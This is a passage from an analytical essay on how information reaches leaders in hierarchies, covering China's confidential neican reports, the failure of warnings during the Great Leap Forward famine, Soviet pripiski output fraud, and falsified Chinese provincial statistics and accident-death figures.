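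Most of these proposals fitted the 1980s leaders' existing aim of making China richer and more advanced. The sixth case comes nearest to a warning. In 1993 Wang and the economist Hu Angang argued in an internal report that the central government had become too weak financially, and the leadership adopted six of their seven recommendations. But Beijing had an obvious reason to like a warning that it had too little money and power.

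Wang chose successful cases, including one of his own, so we cannot infer from them how often a neican works. Only the reports of 1987 and 1993 clearly went through Xinhua's internal service. Several of the others depended on famous names or good connections, which an unknown engineer does not have.

Some internal reports bring bad news and get a response. RealClearWorld's *The Secret Media of China's Leaders* (2010) describes a leaked speech by Xia Lin, a senior Xinhua editor, about the ethnic riots in Xinjiang in July 2009. Xinhua's public stories had played down revenge attacks by Han Chinese on Uighurs. According to Xia, President Hu Jintao cut short a foreign tour only after reading a classified report on the attacks. In 2001 journalists sent the central government an internal report on a mining disaster at Nandan that local officials had covered up. They broke the story on the *People's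 Daily* website the next day. Liebman thinks the internal report probably cleared the way for the public one.

In both cases, the leadership learned of something it wanted to stop, and subordinates or rioters were to blame. Internal reports that persuaded a leader to give up his own policy are much harder to find. Secrecy may hide some examples, but officials have willingly publicised reports of the first kind.

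### Bribes and gatekeepers

In Shanxi province, officials gave reporters cash and gold ingots to cover up a mine accident that killed 38 people. *In Xi's China, even internal reports fall prey to censorship*, a 2022 Associated Press investigation by Kang, uses the case to show how officials and businesspeople manipulated the internal reporting system. The bribery is the kind of bargain Tirole described, with a journalist as the supervisor.

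Officials who cannot bribe a reporter may still be able to block her report through her editor. Liebman learned that someone who gets a critical story blocked by appealing to the editors or to higher officials generally blocks the internal version as well. The internal version's secrecy does not protect it in these cases, because the same editors decide on both.

In a 2018 article, China Media Project pointed out that internal reporting follows the party hierarchy, so provincial officials who control a television station can tone down whatever embarrasses them. Commercial newspapers had once got around this by investigating officials in other provinces, whose party bosses could not punish the papers. The article also describes an internal-reference team from Hebei's provincial television station that went to a rural county to look into pollution. The team's target was a self-described goat-breeding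 cooperative that was making industrial plastic sprays. Assailants beat the reporters, took their equipment and threatened to throw them down a well.

The province apparently wanted to know about that workshop, and a commentary in the *Beijing News* defended the reporters as the province's representatives. The reporters would have had less support for a story about the province itself. The most senior outlets also face limits. The economist Hu Xingdou said in 2004 that some subjects, including military affairs and high-level corruption, were not covered even in neican.

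### Internal reports under Xi

Kang interviewed a dozen Chinese academics, businesspeople and state journalists, many of them anonymously, about what had changed since Xi Jinping took power in 2012. Xi knew the system well, having made a point of befriending reporters from Xinhua and the *People's Daily* when he was governor of Fujian, according to a former journalist who met him there. Under his rule, people grew cautious even in confidential reports. One Xinhua journalist had written neican that helped bring down an executive at a state company, but he could no longer publish such work because, an associate said, the agency could no longer protect him. In late 2015 the party added "improper discussion" of the central leadership's policies to its disciplinary rules, which probably discouraged frankness.

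One story from 2022 shows fairly exactly how far a Chinese expert could go in an internal report. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the expert suggested in such a report that the foreign minister telephone his Ukrainian counterpart. The call took place about a week later, and colleagues congratulated the expert in a group chat. One of them proposed recommending a call from Xi to President Zelenskyy in the next report. The expert replied that such a report would be the last. The story comes from a single unnamed academic, and the minister may have planned to call anyway. But the two suggestions were almost the same, except that the second would have told Xi what to do.

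Another adviser, Hu Wei, believed that China should side with Europe against the war. According to a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, Hu expected his superiors to reject an internal report, so he published an essay on the open internet, where a senior official might notice it. Censors blocked it within hours, but more than 100,000 people had already read it. His choice suggests that even a government adviser could not rely on internal reports to reach senior officials.

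The internet has also changed what goes into the reports. Dimitrov describes a week's survey of public opinion in Jiujiang, a prefecture in Jiangxi province, from documents leaked there in 2014. It drew on 159 items from newspapers, 908 from online media and 509 from discussion forums. The software behind such surveys can sort items into positive, neutral and negative. This method is quick and covers many sources, but censors have already removed posts from the same websites. Suppose people post 100 complaints and 100 posts of praise, and censors delete 80 of the complaints. Only one in six of the remaining posts is critical. Officials could in principle correct for this by counting the deletions, but they cannot count the posts that people decided not to write.

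Others think the leaders remain well informed. A 2021 *South China Morning Post* column, "How China's leaders stay in touch with reality", presented neican as a source of "unvarnished truths". Dimitrov calculated from Xinhua's yearbooks that central leaders wrote pishi on 1,460 of its internal reports in 2005 and on 4,557 in 2011, and he says their attention has grown further since. He concludes from this, the Jiujiang leak and his conversations with Chinese academics in 2023 and 2024 that negative information still reaches the top under Xi.

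The numbers show that communist leaders do read at least some of their reports, but they are weaker evidence that the reports are frank. Both counts date from before Xi took power, and a leader may write instructions on reports that please him as well as on those that alarm him. Dimitrov could read every issue from the Mao years, but for the 2020s he relies mostly on what people tell him. *The Economist* reported in September 2024 that neican avoided criticism of Xi's policies, though they could still contain a great deal of honest reporting on polluted rivers and corrupt county heads. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, since Dimitrov writes mainly about popular discontent and Kang's sources mainly about decisions made at the top.

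Dimitrov's example from 2024 raises a different doubt, about whether officials act on internal reports. That July the *Beijing News* revealed that tanker trucks were carrying cooking oil after hauling fuel made from coal, without anyone cleaning the tanks. By the end of August the authorities had arrested two drivers, penalised three companies and drafted new rules. Dimitrov strongly suspects that internal reports had described the practice months or even years earlier, and that the newspaper story was planned to make the government look responsive. Nobody can check this until the documents are released. If he is right, officials knew that people were eating contaminated oil and did little about it until the newspaper published the story.

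## How reports and inspections failed during the Great Leap Forward famine

China's leaders already had classified bulletins, complaint letters, a political police and a nationwide network of party committees when the country's worst famine of the twentieth century began. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) cites estimates of 16 to 30 million deaths, and the historian Frank Dikötter puts the toll at 45 million or more. The government exported grain through the two worst years and organised no general relief until early 1961.

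Mao launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to turn China into an industrial power within a few years. Peasants had to join large communes, and about 41 million workers left farming in the first year, mostly for industry. The state had been the only legal buyer of grain since 1953. It took part of each harvest for the cities and for export, and sold some back to villages that ran short. From 1958 the amount it took depended on an estimate of the coming harvest, so when officials exaggerated the estimate, the state took grain that people needed to eat.

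### Record harvests

By then caution had become dangerous. Early in 1958 Mao forced Premier Zhou Enlai and the economic planner Chen Yun to confess that they had been wrong to want slower growth, and Pan Fusheng, the leader of Henan province, lost his post. The Shanghai party secretary, Ke Qingshi, who said people should obey Mao blindly, rose to the Politburo.

On 8 June, village officials in Henan claimed a wheat harvest of 2,015 *jin* per *mu*, or about 15 tonnes per hectare. Mao put ordinary yields at one or two hundred *jin*. Other localities claimed higher yields within days, and by September Guangdong was claiming 60,437 *jin* for rice. *Misjudgment and Persistence* (Wang Li-jian, 2022) traces the rising claims in the *People's Daily*, up to a county in Guangxi that claimed over 130,000 *jin* after packing the plants from about 60 *mu* into one field.

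Provinces also exaggerated their harvests. Fan and colleagues compare what 22 of them reported for 1958 with figures that statisticians corrected after the famine. Shandong overstated its harvest by 307.8% and Sichuan, the most populous province, by 100%. Jilin overstated the least, by 13.4%. Together, the 22 provinces reported 417 million tons but had harvested 186 million.

Leaders who inspected the countryside themselves came back more confident. In Shandong that August, the head of a cooperative told Mao that land that used to yield two or three hundred *jin* would now yield 40,000, and Mao praised his ambition. Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, heard a forecast of 10,000 *jin* in Jiangsu and asked whether more was possible. Chen Yi, a vice-premier, wrote that he had seen sweet potato fields in Guangdong that yielded a million. Local officials staged these tours, and a visitor on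 a planned route would naturally see the field into which rice had been moved from other fields. Scientists were not much help either. Qian Xuesen, who headed the Institute of Mechanics, had calculated from the available energy that one *mu* could produce about 8,000 *jin* of starch a year.

Mao doubted some of the reports. In November 1958 he told officials in Hubei that he did not believe a claim of 10,000 *jin*, and the following February he explained to provincial leaders how people faked the records. But in April he said that correcting all the false claims at once would bring everything down. The central government also tried to allow for exaggeration. Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier for agriculture, told Mao that, after allowing for it, the 1958 harvest would be 425 million tons, or 375 million at worst. The actual harvest was about 200 million tons. Unlike the boss in Prendergast's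 model, Tan evidently had little idea how much his subordinates were exaggerating.

The leaders then worried about what to do with the surplus. Mao proposed sowing less grain, and the sown area fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. Grain exports rose from 2.1 million tons in 1957 to 4.2 million in 1959, and were still 2.7 million in 1960.

### What reached Beijing before Lushan

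Fan and colleagues argue that the central government had no other systematic way to check what the provinces told it. The state had closed the grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal shortages, and the newspapers were full of reports of record harvests. Provincial leaders controlled the local statisticians. Xue Muqiao, who ran the national statistics bureau, later recalled advising its provincial directors to report whatever farm figures pleased their leaders, and to keep the real ones in case Beijing asked.

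This seems about right for the size of the harvest, but news of hunger did get through. Bernstein (2013), reviewing Zhou Xun's edited collection of party documents, *The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, describes a summary of telephone reports that the Central Committee's General Office distributed on 25 April 1958. It covered hunger in 16 provinces and regions, including 1.3 million people without food supplies in Anhui and 795 deaths since December in one Gansu county. The compilers blamed local officials for failing to find the shortages, and mentioned that those officials feared being called rightists.

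Xinhua's internal bulletin also carried news of starvation. Song Yongyi's preface to *The Chinese Great Leap Forward/Great Famine Database* (2013) uses the bulletin and other classified papers to describe an episode in Yunnan in 1957–58 in which as many as 20,000 people starved.

Mao responded to some of these reports. In October 1958 he was concerned to learn that 40,000 people had starved in Yunnan. That autumn, according to Bernstein's earlier article, *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), he condemned officials for working peasants to exhaustion without enough food or rest, and recognised that pressure against "rightists" was a major cause. On 17 April 1959 he told Zhou Enlai to prepare a document with a heading about 25.17 million people in 15 provinces having nothing to eat, and to send it to the party secretaries of those provinces.

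A warning with a number and a list of provinces had reached the top, and Mao had believed it enough to respond. But the document went to the same secretaries who had exaggerated their harvests. When a few local officials reported shortages that year, the centre asked them to find solutions themselves. Some months later they replied that the problem was under control, although it had got worse. Beijing knew about the hunger but had no good way to find out whether anyone had relieved it.

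### Lushan and the search for hidden grain

When the leadership met at Lushan in July 1959, Mao was still talking of curbing exaggeration. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote him a letter criticising the Leap's excesses and the false reports. The letter did not mention famine, but Mao treated it as an attack on the Leap itself, purged Peng and started a new campaign against rightists.

The party labelled 3.65 million officials as rightists in 1959–60, and admitted in May 1961 that it had been wrong about 70% of them. Bernstein infers that many of them must have refused to take part in the violence of those months or otherwise opposed it. They were presumably also the officials most likely to pass on a warning.

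Mao welcomed good news. At the end of August he circulated a cheerful report from Guizhou on its grain supply and used it to mock the critics. The province's police later counted more than 2.5 million people who had starved there between 1959 and 1961, nearly 15% of the population.

Officials now had to deliver grain from harvests that did not exist, and many claimed that peasants were hiding it. In one Sichuan county, officials tortured party secretaries and accountants to make them find the supposed grain, and they in turn went home and tortured villagers. A commune secretary there announced that anyone who did not join in the beatings was a rightist. The claim that peasants were hiding grain also protected the false figures, because an empty storehouse could count as evidence of a good harvest that they had concealed.

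Villagers also wrote letters, but Zhou's collection has six cases in which investigators later found that local authorities had intercepted letters to Mao, the Central Committee or the provincial committee. A county secretary in Guizhou ordered the police to withhold 100 letters. One was to Mao from a propaganda official who described faked output and mass starvation, and his superiors had him publicly humiliated and sent to hard labour. In Sichuan, some villagers walked to other counties to post their letters. Investigators later judged letters from ordinary people in that county "fairly accurate".

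Dimitrov's argument that people with a grievance have good reason to tell the truth fits this case well. But complaint letters are private only if the post office keeps them private, and in these counties the police worked for the people the letters accused.

On 30 April 1960, in the worst year of the famine, Mao talked to senior officials on his train in Tianjin. According to Wang, Tan Zhenlin assured Mao that deaths were isolated cases and that the peasants had rosy faces. Mao suspected that peasants were hiding grain. Tan agreed that they had plenty, and Mao said he felt a little better. Mao also accepted an assurance that the year's harvest would exceed 300 million tons, but it came to about half that.

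A party document of 19 June makes it harder to believe that leaders were unaware of the shortages. It reported that Beijing had enough grain for seven days and Tianjin for ten, and that Shanghai had almost no rice. It also included a plan to buy five million tons for export. Leaders who believed that grain was being hidden could still have blamed the shortages on collection and transport, but by then they knew that something had gone badly wrong.

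### Xinyang and the investigations

About a million people died in Xinyang, a prefecture in southern Henan, between October 1959 and April 1960. *The politics of death*, an article by O'Neill in the *South China Morning Post*, says that the local government took their food and forcibly stopped them from leaving. Roadblocks also kept news of the famine from getting out. According to the journalist Yang Jisheng, a report reached Mao only on 24 October 1960, six months after that period.

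The report shocked Mao, though he still held that two-thirds of the prefecture was in excellent shape, and within weeks he said the same of two-thirds of the country. He blamed class enemies who had supposedly seized power locally. But he also ordered investigations and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw, which suggests he had little faith in his party committees.

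Liu Shaoqi went to his native Hunan in 1961. Hu Jiwei, a *People's Daily* editor who assisted him there, recalls in a foreword to the same database that Liu told journalists that having newspapers during the Leap had been worse than having none. Hu also thought that Mao had sent the teams out to prove that others were at fault. Even so, the government changed its policies, importing 5.8 million tons of grain in 1961, taking less from the villages and sending millions of workers back to the countryside. Fan and colleagues estimate that excess deaths fell from 10.1 million in 1960 to 2.1 million in 1961.

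### What the grain shipments reveal

Fan and colleagues use each level of government's grain decisions to infer what it knew about the famine. The centre decided how much grain left each province. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much to sell back to villages, and they could quietly draw on local granaries for this. If both levels knew about the famine and wanted to relieve it, both should have adjusted these decisions in response.

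They use data on 28 provinces from 1954 to 1966. In simplified form, their equation is

*y*ᵢₜ = *a*ᵢ + *b*ₜ + *β*ₜ*F*ᵢₜ + *cX*ᵢₜ + error

Here *y* is the grain sent out of province *i* in year *t* or, in a second set of regressions, the grain sold back to the province's villages. Both are measured relative to their 1955–57 averages. *F* is the severity of the famine, *a* and *b* account for lasting differences between provinces and for nationwide shocks, and *X* includes variables such as population and rainfall. The coefficient of interest, *β*, measures the response to famine and can differ from year to year.

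They measure severity in four ways: the fall in the harvest, excess deaths, the size of each birth cohort in the 1990 census, and child deaths from a 1988 survey of women. With the first measure, *β* shows how many tons moved for each ton of harvest lost:

| Year | Change in grain sent out, per 100 tons lost | Change in grain sold back, per 100 tons lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | −28 | +22 |
| 1956 | −29 | +26 |
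| 1958 | −3 | +13 |
| 1959 | +4 | +15 |
| 1960 | −4 | +11 |
| 1961 | −12 | +5 |

After the floods of 1954 and 1956, the centre took much less grain from the provinces that had lost some. Its response to such losses was statistically indistinguishable from zero from 1958 to 1960, then reappeared in 1961. Provinces, by contrast, sold more grain back to their villages in all these years. With the three other measures, harder-hit provinces sent out more grain in 1959.

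This is good evidence that provincial officials knew of the famine by 1959. Their secret relief probably saved some lives, but it also added to the deception, because they had to misreport the stocks they were using up.

The evidence that the centre did not know is weaker. A new system introduced in 1958 fixed the grain each province owed or received on the basis of 1957 levels, and shipments stopped following harvests that same year, before most of the deaths. A well-informed government that kept to the fixed amounts would have left much the same pattern. Taking grain out of a province also causes deaths there, which may explain part of the 1959 result. And the method assumes that the centre would have helped if it had known. Fan and colleagues give reasons for this, chiefly that peasants were the party's base and that Mao did reverse his policies in the end. But Mao had a count of the hungry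 in April 1959, and that year's shipments did not favour the provinces that had lost most. (The paper is also a preliminary draft, which misdates the Lushan meeting to November.)

### Rigid quotas and ambitious secretaries

In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61*, the working paper version of a 2015 article, Meng, Qian and Yared report that food production in 1959 was almost three times what the population needed to survive, yet more people died in the regions that produced more food per head. They attribute this to a planning system that could not easily collect new information or respond to it.

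In a hypothetical example, two provinces each need 100 units of grain. Planners expect one to harvest 200 units and the other 120, so they set quotas of 100 and 20. If both harvests are a fifth smaller than expected and the quotas stay the same, the more productive province keeps 60 units and the other keeps 76, even if nobody lies.

Fan and colleagues object that the system was normally more flexible. In every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960, the state took less from provinces whose harvests had fallen. This suggests that exaggeration made an awkward system much deadlier.

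Kung and Chen (2011) found in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* that provinces run by alternate members of the Central Committee, who could still hope for full membership, handed over more grain than provinces run by full members. An ambitious secretary had a reason to send too much grain even if he knew the exact size of his harvest, so better statistics alone would not have stopped him. Poverty also affected the death toll. Ó Gráda (2011), in *Great Leap into Famine*, a review of Dikötter's book, notes that harvest shortfalls and regional income together account for about half of the variation in excess deaths.

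### What Mao knew

In *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, Dikötter writes that Mao knew of the horror from many reports and pressed for more grain anyway. His most striking evidence is the minutes of a meeting in Shanghai on 25 March 1959, at which Mao said it was better for half the people to die so that the other half could eat their fill.

Bernstein thinks this was hyperbole, of a kind Mao also used about nuclear war, and points out that Mao was worrying about the 25 million hungry only weeks later. The historian Anthony Garnaut argued in 2013 that Mao was talking about large industrial projects, not peasants, and wanted to halve their number so that the rest would have enough materials. This fits fairly well with the sentence just before, in which Mao warns against spreading resources evenly. Some people still took him literally. Soon afterwards, a poster in Shandong said that Chairman Mao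 had ordered half the population to starve.

Yang Jisheng, whose book *Tombstone* also rests on party records, mainly blames Mao's policies for the famine. A reviewer on the blog The Peking Duck prefers Yang's portrait of Mao to Dikötter's, which leaves the impression that Mao knew all along. Ó Gráda adds that one could read Dikötter's own narrative as showing that Beijing took a long time to grasp the scale of the disaster.

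These accounts conflict less if we separate what Mao knew about the risk of famine from what he knew about the death toll. By the spring of 1959 he certainly knew that his policies could starve people, and had said so. It is much less clear whether he knew before October 1960 that they were killing millions of people. But he had purged the minister who criticised the Leap, and he welcomed reassurance from Tan despite having reason to doubt it. Bernstein calls this wilfulness, which seems to fit the evidence better than either ignorance or a plan to let people die.

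### The step at which the warnings failed

Villagers and local officials noticed the famine, and many of them recorded it in letters and probably in Xue's second set of figures. In the spring of 1959, Mao received the warning and largely believed it, but it failed because he left relief to the provinces and continued the Great Leap Forward.

After Lushan, warnings failed mainly at the third step. Officials stopped passing them up because of what had happened to Peng, and they intercepted letters from people who tried to go around them. The warnings that still got through often failed at the fourth step, because leaders could blame any shortage on hidden grain. This was a common-cause failure, since the press, the police, the statisticians and the party committees all kept quiet because the policy was Mao's.

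About two-thirds of the 121 documents in Zhou's collection date from 1961 and 1962, after Mao had asked what happened. The party collected this information through much the same committees and health departments it had had all along, and they quickly produced detailed and often gruesome reports. The reports described the crimes of officials in counties, communes and villages but, according to Bernstein, shed no light on the role of the provincial secretaries.

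## False figures under plan targets, from Soviet industry to Chinese statistics

The Chinese officials who invented harvest figures in 1958 did so during a political campaign. Soviet managers falsified their figures in ordinary years too, because the state rewarded them for meeting output targets and relied on them to report their own output. The Russian word for this invented output was *pripiski*, or "add-ons". Chinese local officials have since falsified figures for growth rates and tax revenue, and probably for deaths and air pollution.

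### A manager ten tonnes short

When a bonus depends on a figure, reporting the figure also claims the bonus. Suppose a cement works has a plan of 1,000 tonnes a month, and its director earns 1,000 roubles plus a bonus of 300 if he meets the plan. If he has 990 tonnes on the last day of the month, inventing ten more would bring him 300 roubles, or 30 roubles a tonne. At 900 tonnes he would have to invent 100 tonnes for the same bonus, and at 1,005 he would have little reason to invent any.

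If a director thinks inspectors have a 5% chance of catching him, he gains by lying unless the punishment would hurt him more than losing 5,700 roubles, nearly six months' salary. The bonus assumed here is realistic. *Forging Success* (Harrison 2010) cites earlier research showing that a Soviet director who missed the plan by one percentage point lost a bonus of 20 to 50% of his basic salary.

The director may intend to make up the missing ten tonnes early the next month. But if the works again produces 990 tonnes, he will end that month 20 tonnes short, and after a year at that rate he will be 120 tonnes short.

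In 1943 a tank factory in Chelyabinsk reported output it had not yet produced. On 31 August it told Moscow it had met the August plan, which it did not complete until 15 September. At the end of September it still had to produce 44% of that month's plan. The provincial party secretary found out and told the director to catch up quietly by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported that it had met 100.3% of the September plan. The minister then congratulated the director on winning third prize in a national competition, and the workers, who knew they had not earned it, began to grumble. Harrison thinks this is probably how the scheme came to light.

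### Who took part in Soviet frauds

Émigrés had told Western researchers that small lies were common in Soviet reports and large ones rare. Harrison checked this against two sets of secret records. One summarises 59 of the 160 trials that followed a 1946 decree against pripiski. The other comes from the Communist Party's control commission, which investigated party members, and contains 88 cases between 1943 and 1962 that investigators considered proven.

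The frauds in these records were large, averaging 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party cases. The average loss to the state was about 125,000 roubles in the trials and 1.7 million in the party cases, when monthly wages averaged between 570 and 1,000 roubles. The records cover only people who were caught, so Harrison infers that far more small frauds went unrecorded.

He sorts the party cases by method (some involved more than one):

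| Method | Cases | Share in farming |
|---|---|---|
| Using hidden stocks, workers or land | 5 | 20% |
| Counting output before it was finished | 21 | 0% |
| Simple fraud, such as fictional or substandard goods | 15 | 20% |
| Joint schemes between seller and buyer | 23 | 96% |
| Unclear | 31 | 19% |

The buyer would normally be the first to notice that goods were missing, so a supplier often needed his help to hide a shortfall. In 1960, officials in the Ovruch district of Ukraine gave collective farms receipts for 2,000 tonnes of potatoes that the farms were supposedly storing until spring. The state procurement office paid 340 roubles a tonne for them, or 680,000 roubles. In spring there were no potatoes to deliver, so the farms bought them back, on paper, at the retail price of 700 roubles a tonne. The farms lost 720,000 roubles but could show that they had met the plan, and the procurement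 office could show a normal trading profit. The workers in the industrial towns of eastern Ukraine who should have eaten the potatoes went hungry.

Local officials were supposed to catch such frauds, but they too needed to report that their district had met its plan. Local officials made up about a fifth of the 454 people implicated in the party cases, but only about one in twenty of the defendants in the trials.

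The buyer, the party secretary and the director could all confirm the same story, so Moscow gained little by asking all three. Exposure often depended on someone outside the arrangement or with a grievance. In every case involving hidden reserves, an insider had complained about the manager's other abuses, such as nepotism. In Chelyabinsk, tenants protested when the city accepted 36 unfinished blocks of flats, some without roofs. The newspapers criticised the city, but the provincial party defended the people responsible.

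Punishment was harsh during campaigns and light otherwise. Courts convicted 242 of the 249 people prosecuted between October 1946 and January 1947 and sentenced four to death. But four in five party cases ended with a transfer to another post or something milder, which probably cost most directors well under the 5,700 roubles in the example. Harrison attributes the leniency to a shortage of experienced managers and to plans that were sometimes impossible. A false report spared the leadership from admitting that it had set the wrong target.

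The economist Alec Nove suggested in 1956 that such cheating need not distort growth rates. If managers exaggerate output by the same proportion every year, the reported growth rate is still correct. If they exaggerate by 5% one year and 10% the next, a stagnant economy appears to grow by nearly 5%. Harrison found that cases peaked during the war, in 1952, and most sharply in 1960, and that frauds were larger in years with more cases. The sample is small, averaging fewer than five cases a year, but the last peak coincided with a national scandal.

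### Meat from Ryazan and cotton from Uzbekistan

In December 1958 Nikita Khrushchev began a campaign to match American meat consumption per head by 1965. Meat deliveries had to rise from 8 million tonnes to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, party secretary of Ryazan, a rural province near Moscow, made ambitious promises. Khrushchev endorsed them publicly, and other provinces made similar ones.

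Ryazan first increased its meat deliveries sharply by slaughtering much of its livestock, including horses. Officials also counted future deliveries as current ones and moved meat between provinces so that the state counted it more than once. A district in Kalinin province had inflated its butter deliveries in 1958. Its officials sent farm representatives to buy dairy products at retail prices from shops in Moscow and Leningrad, then sold them to the state at the lower procurement price. They collected 1.5 tonnes this way, towards a plan of 38.4 tonnes.

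This ruined Ryazan's collective farms. The historian Oleg Khlevniuk, whom Harrison cites, found that by October 1960 they had 2.6 million roubles in the bank and owed 350 million. Many could not pay their peasants, who stopped coming to work.

Farm chairmen, buyers and local party leaders took part in these schemes. The control commission had received warnings about false reports in agriculture, but it later apologised for failing to collate them or inform the Central Committee. The fraud eventually came to light because the reported meat never reached people's tables. The scandal became public in January 1961. Larionov shot himself, other regional leaders fell into disgrace, and in May the government introduced prison terms of up to three years for false accounting. Leonid Brezhnev called the affair "a shameful business" in notes for the speech that triggered Khrushchev's dismissal in 1964.

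Harrison argues that the lying probably did less harm than honest compliance would have, because Larionov could only have come closer to his promises by killing even more animals. This is reasonable, but whether it holds depends on what the state does with the figures. In China in 1958, the state based its grain collection on false harvest figures.

The Uzbek cotton affair of the 1970s and early 1980s lasted longer and made more people rich. Farms and processing plants signed for cotton that nobody had grown, Moscow paid for it, and officials at every level of the republic took a share. Some textile mills elsewhere in the Soviet Union accepted bribes to sign for wagons that arrived short or empty. Sharaf Rashidov, who had led the Uzbek party since 1959, was on good terms with Brezhnev.

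Moscow began to investigate seriously only after Brezhnev died in November 1982 and Yuri Andropov, a former head of the KGB, succeeded him. In April 1983 the KGB arrested the head of Bukhara's economic-crime police for bribery. Prosecutors from Moscow then worked their way up to Brezhnev's son-in-law, a deputy interior minister, who was convicted in 1988 of taking bribes. Prosecutors claimed that the state had paid billions of roubles for fictional cotton, but critics accused them of coercing confessions, so the totals may be unreliable. The KGB had had an Uzbek branch all along, so what changed in 1983 was probably the leadership's willingness to act on what the branch could find.

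### What Chinese provinces admitted

In January 2017 the governor of Liaoning, Chen Qiufa, told the provincial legislature that many of the province's cities and counties had reported fraudulent economic figures from 2011 to 2014. Tang reports in *Chinese province admits to cooking its books* that some had inflated their fiscal income by up to 23%. Chen became governor in 2015, so the fraud he admitted had occurred under his predecessors.

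Officials in Beijing already knew about the fraud in Liaoning. A central inspection group had warned the province about widespread data fraud in 2014, according to Shine's *Liaoning lies expose woes of collecting financial data*. State auditors reported in 2016 that the exaggeration had grown each year from 2011 to 2014, and party discipline inspectors found fabrication throughout the province, according to Caixin Global's *Officials Come Clean About Cooking the Books* (2018). The National Bureau of Statistics later cut its estimate of Liaoning's GDP by more than 20%, according to *Officials reveal falsification of statistical reporting in two Chinese provinces* (2017), a bulletin from BOFIT, a research institute at Finland's central bank.

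Growth targets still gave Liaoning's officials a reason to inflate figures after the province admitted falsifying them. In the same week as the admission, Chen announced a target of about 6.5% for 2017, up from about 6% the year before. Liaoning's economy had shrunk by 2.2% in the first nine months of 2016, according to Caixin Global's *Liaoning Government Admits False Growth Data from 2011-14* (2017). An official quoted in the article said that "bragging is taxable as well", presumably because a province that claims more revenue can expect less help from Beijing.

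Other regions made similar admissions in January 2018. Inner Mongolia said it had invented about 40% of its industrial output and 26% of its fiscal revenue for 2016. One of its cities, Baotou, had reported roughly double its actual revenue, according to BOFIT's *New cases of fudged statistics at provincial and local levels* (2018). Binhai, a development zone in the city of Tianjin, lowered its 2016 GDP figure from 1 trillion yuan to 665.4 billion. Tianjin's official radio network announced this on social media and deleted the post within hours, but the *People's Daily* and other official media confirmed it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Why Chinese officials are suddenly coming clean over cooking the books*. Part of Binhai's reduction came from a change in the method of calculation, so fraud may not account for all of it.

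That September the statistics bureau publicly named Binhai and four other localities where statistical staff had told companies to fabricate their returns or had filled in the returns themselves. Some of the Binhai companies had stopped operating. In Kailu county in Inner Mongolia, local authorities offered rewards to companies that sent in altered figures, and about 35 did so, according to Caixin Global's *Five Regions Caught Telling Companies to Cook Their Books* (2018).

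After a national economic census, Tianjin lowered its 2018 GDP by 29%, Jilin by 25.3% and Heilongjiang by 21.5%. Shandong made the largest cut in yuan terms, 982.1 billion. Caixin Global's *Nearly Half of Chinese Local Governments Revise 2018 GDP Down* (2020) attributes some of these revisions to a crackdown on falsification and some to the correction of honest errors.

The central government's inspectors and auditors caught provinces in these cases, but slowly. Liaoning's figures had been false for about three years when the inspection group gave its warning, and another two or three years passed before the governor admitted it. In September 2024 the national legislature amended the Statistics Law to strengthen supervision and penalties, and enforcement in 2025 and 2026 is based on the amended law. Heavier penalties make lying riskier, but officials can still benefit from falsely reporting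 that they met growth targets. The statistics bureau is also a poor judge of national figures that embarrass the leadership, because it belongs to the State Council, which sets the national growth target.

### Checking the national total

China's National Bureau of Statistics has long known that local figures are too high. Its local branches are legally required to follow its procedures, but local governments fund them and decide on promotions. The bureau therefore calculates national GDP separately, using local survey data together with censuses and administrative records. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compares the two sets of figures. In the 1990s, the provinces' combined GDP was lower than the national figure. From the mid-2000s it was about 5% higher, and the whole excess came from industry.

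Correcting figures by a constant 5% works only if the exaggeration also stays at 5%, as in Nove's argument. To test this, Chen and colleagues used receipts from value-added tax, which firms pay on the difference between their sales and what they buy from other firms. A company that invents output should owe tax on it, so faking its tax payments costs more than faking its survey returns. The official figures matched the tax data fairly well until 2007–08 but not afterwards. Chen and colleagues estimate that annual growth from 2010 to 2016 was about 1.8 percentage points lower than the official rate. If the official rate was 8% a year, the economy would have been about 10% smaller by 2016 than the published figures implied.

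As a second check, they estimated how local GDP before 2008 was related to night lights in satellite images, electricity use, rail freight, trade and national tax revenue. They then used that relationship to predict GDP after 2008, and again found the official corrections too small.

Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin, also using night lights, argued in 2017 that official figures might instead understate China's growth. The disagreement is partly about whether indicators such as electricity use and rail freight still tracked output as they had before. An economy that moves from steel to services needs less of both for each yuan of output, so a model based on earlier years could underestimate its growth. Tax receipts can likewise fall behind output when the government changes tax rates or rebates. Chen and colleagues allow for differences in economic structure between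 regions, and their two methods broadly agree about which provinces exaggerated most, so the evidence of local exaggeration is stronger than the evidence for the exact figure of 1.8 points. Their results cannot show whether the bureau lacked the data to correct the figures properly or did not try hard enough.

### Deaths just below the ceiling

In 2004 China gave each province annual limits on accidental deaths, known as "death ceilings". Exceeding one would harm officials' chances of promotion. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, compared reported deaths with the ceilings and found a sharp break at the limit in every category of accident.

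Suppose a province has a ceiling of 100 deaths in coal mines. Accidents are partly a matter of luck, so across many provinces and years, about as many totals should fall just above the limit as just below it. If totals of 98, 99 and 100 are common while 101, 102 and 103 are rare, officials have probably left some deaths out or moved them into another category or year. Safer mines would lower totals generally but would not produce a gap just above 100. Some officials may instead close their mines in December when they get near the limit, which would also produce a gap but would save lives, at least temporarily.

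Reported deaths fell further in provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives. Fisman and Wang take this to mean that incentives at different levels reinforce each other. But the cities' reports could also have become less honest, since the same incentives reward officials for hiding deaths. Either way, a leader who looks at the totals will find it hardest to tell a safe province from a deceptive one when the totals are just below the ceiling.

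### Taking the measurement away

The usual remedy is to stop officials from measuring their own performance, and China has tried this with economic statistics. Since 2012, larger industrial firms have entered their figures directly into an online database controlled by the national statistics bureau, and the bureau took over calculating provincial GDP starting with the 2019 accounts. Local officials no longer handle the totals, but they can still tell companies what figures to enter, as they did in Kailu.

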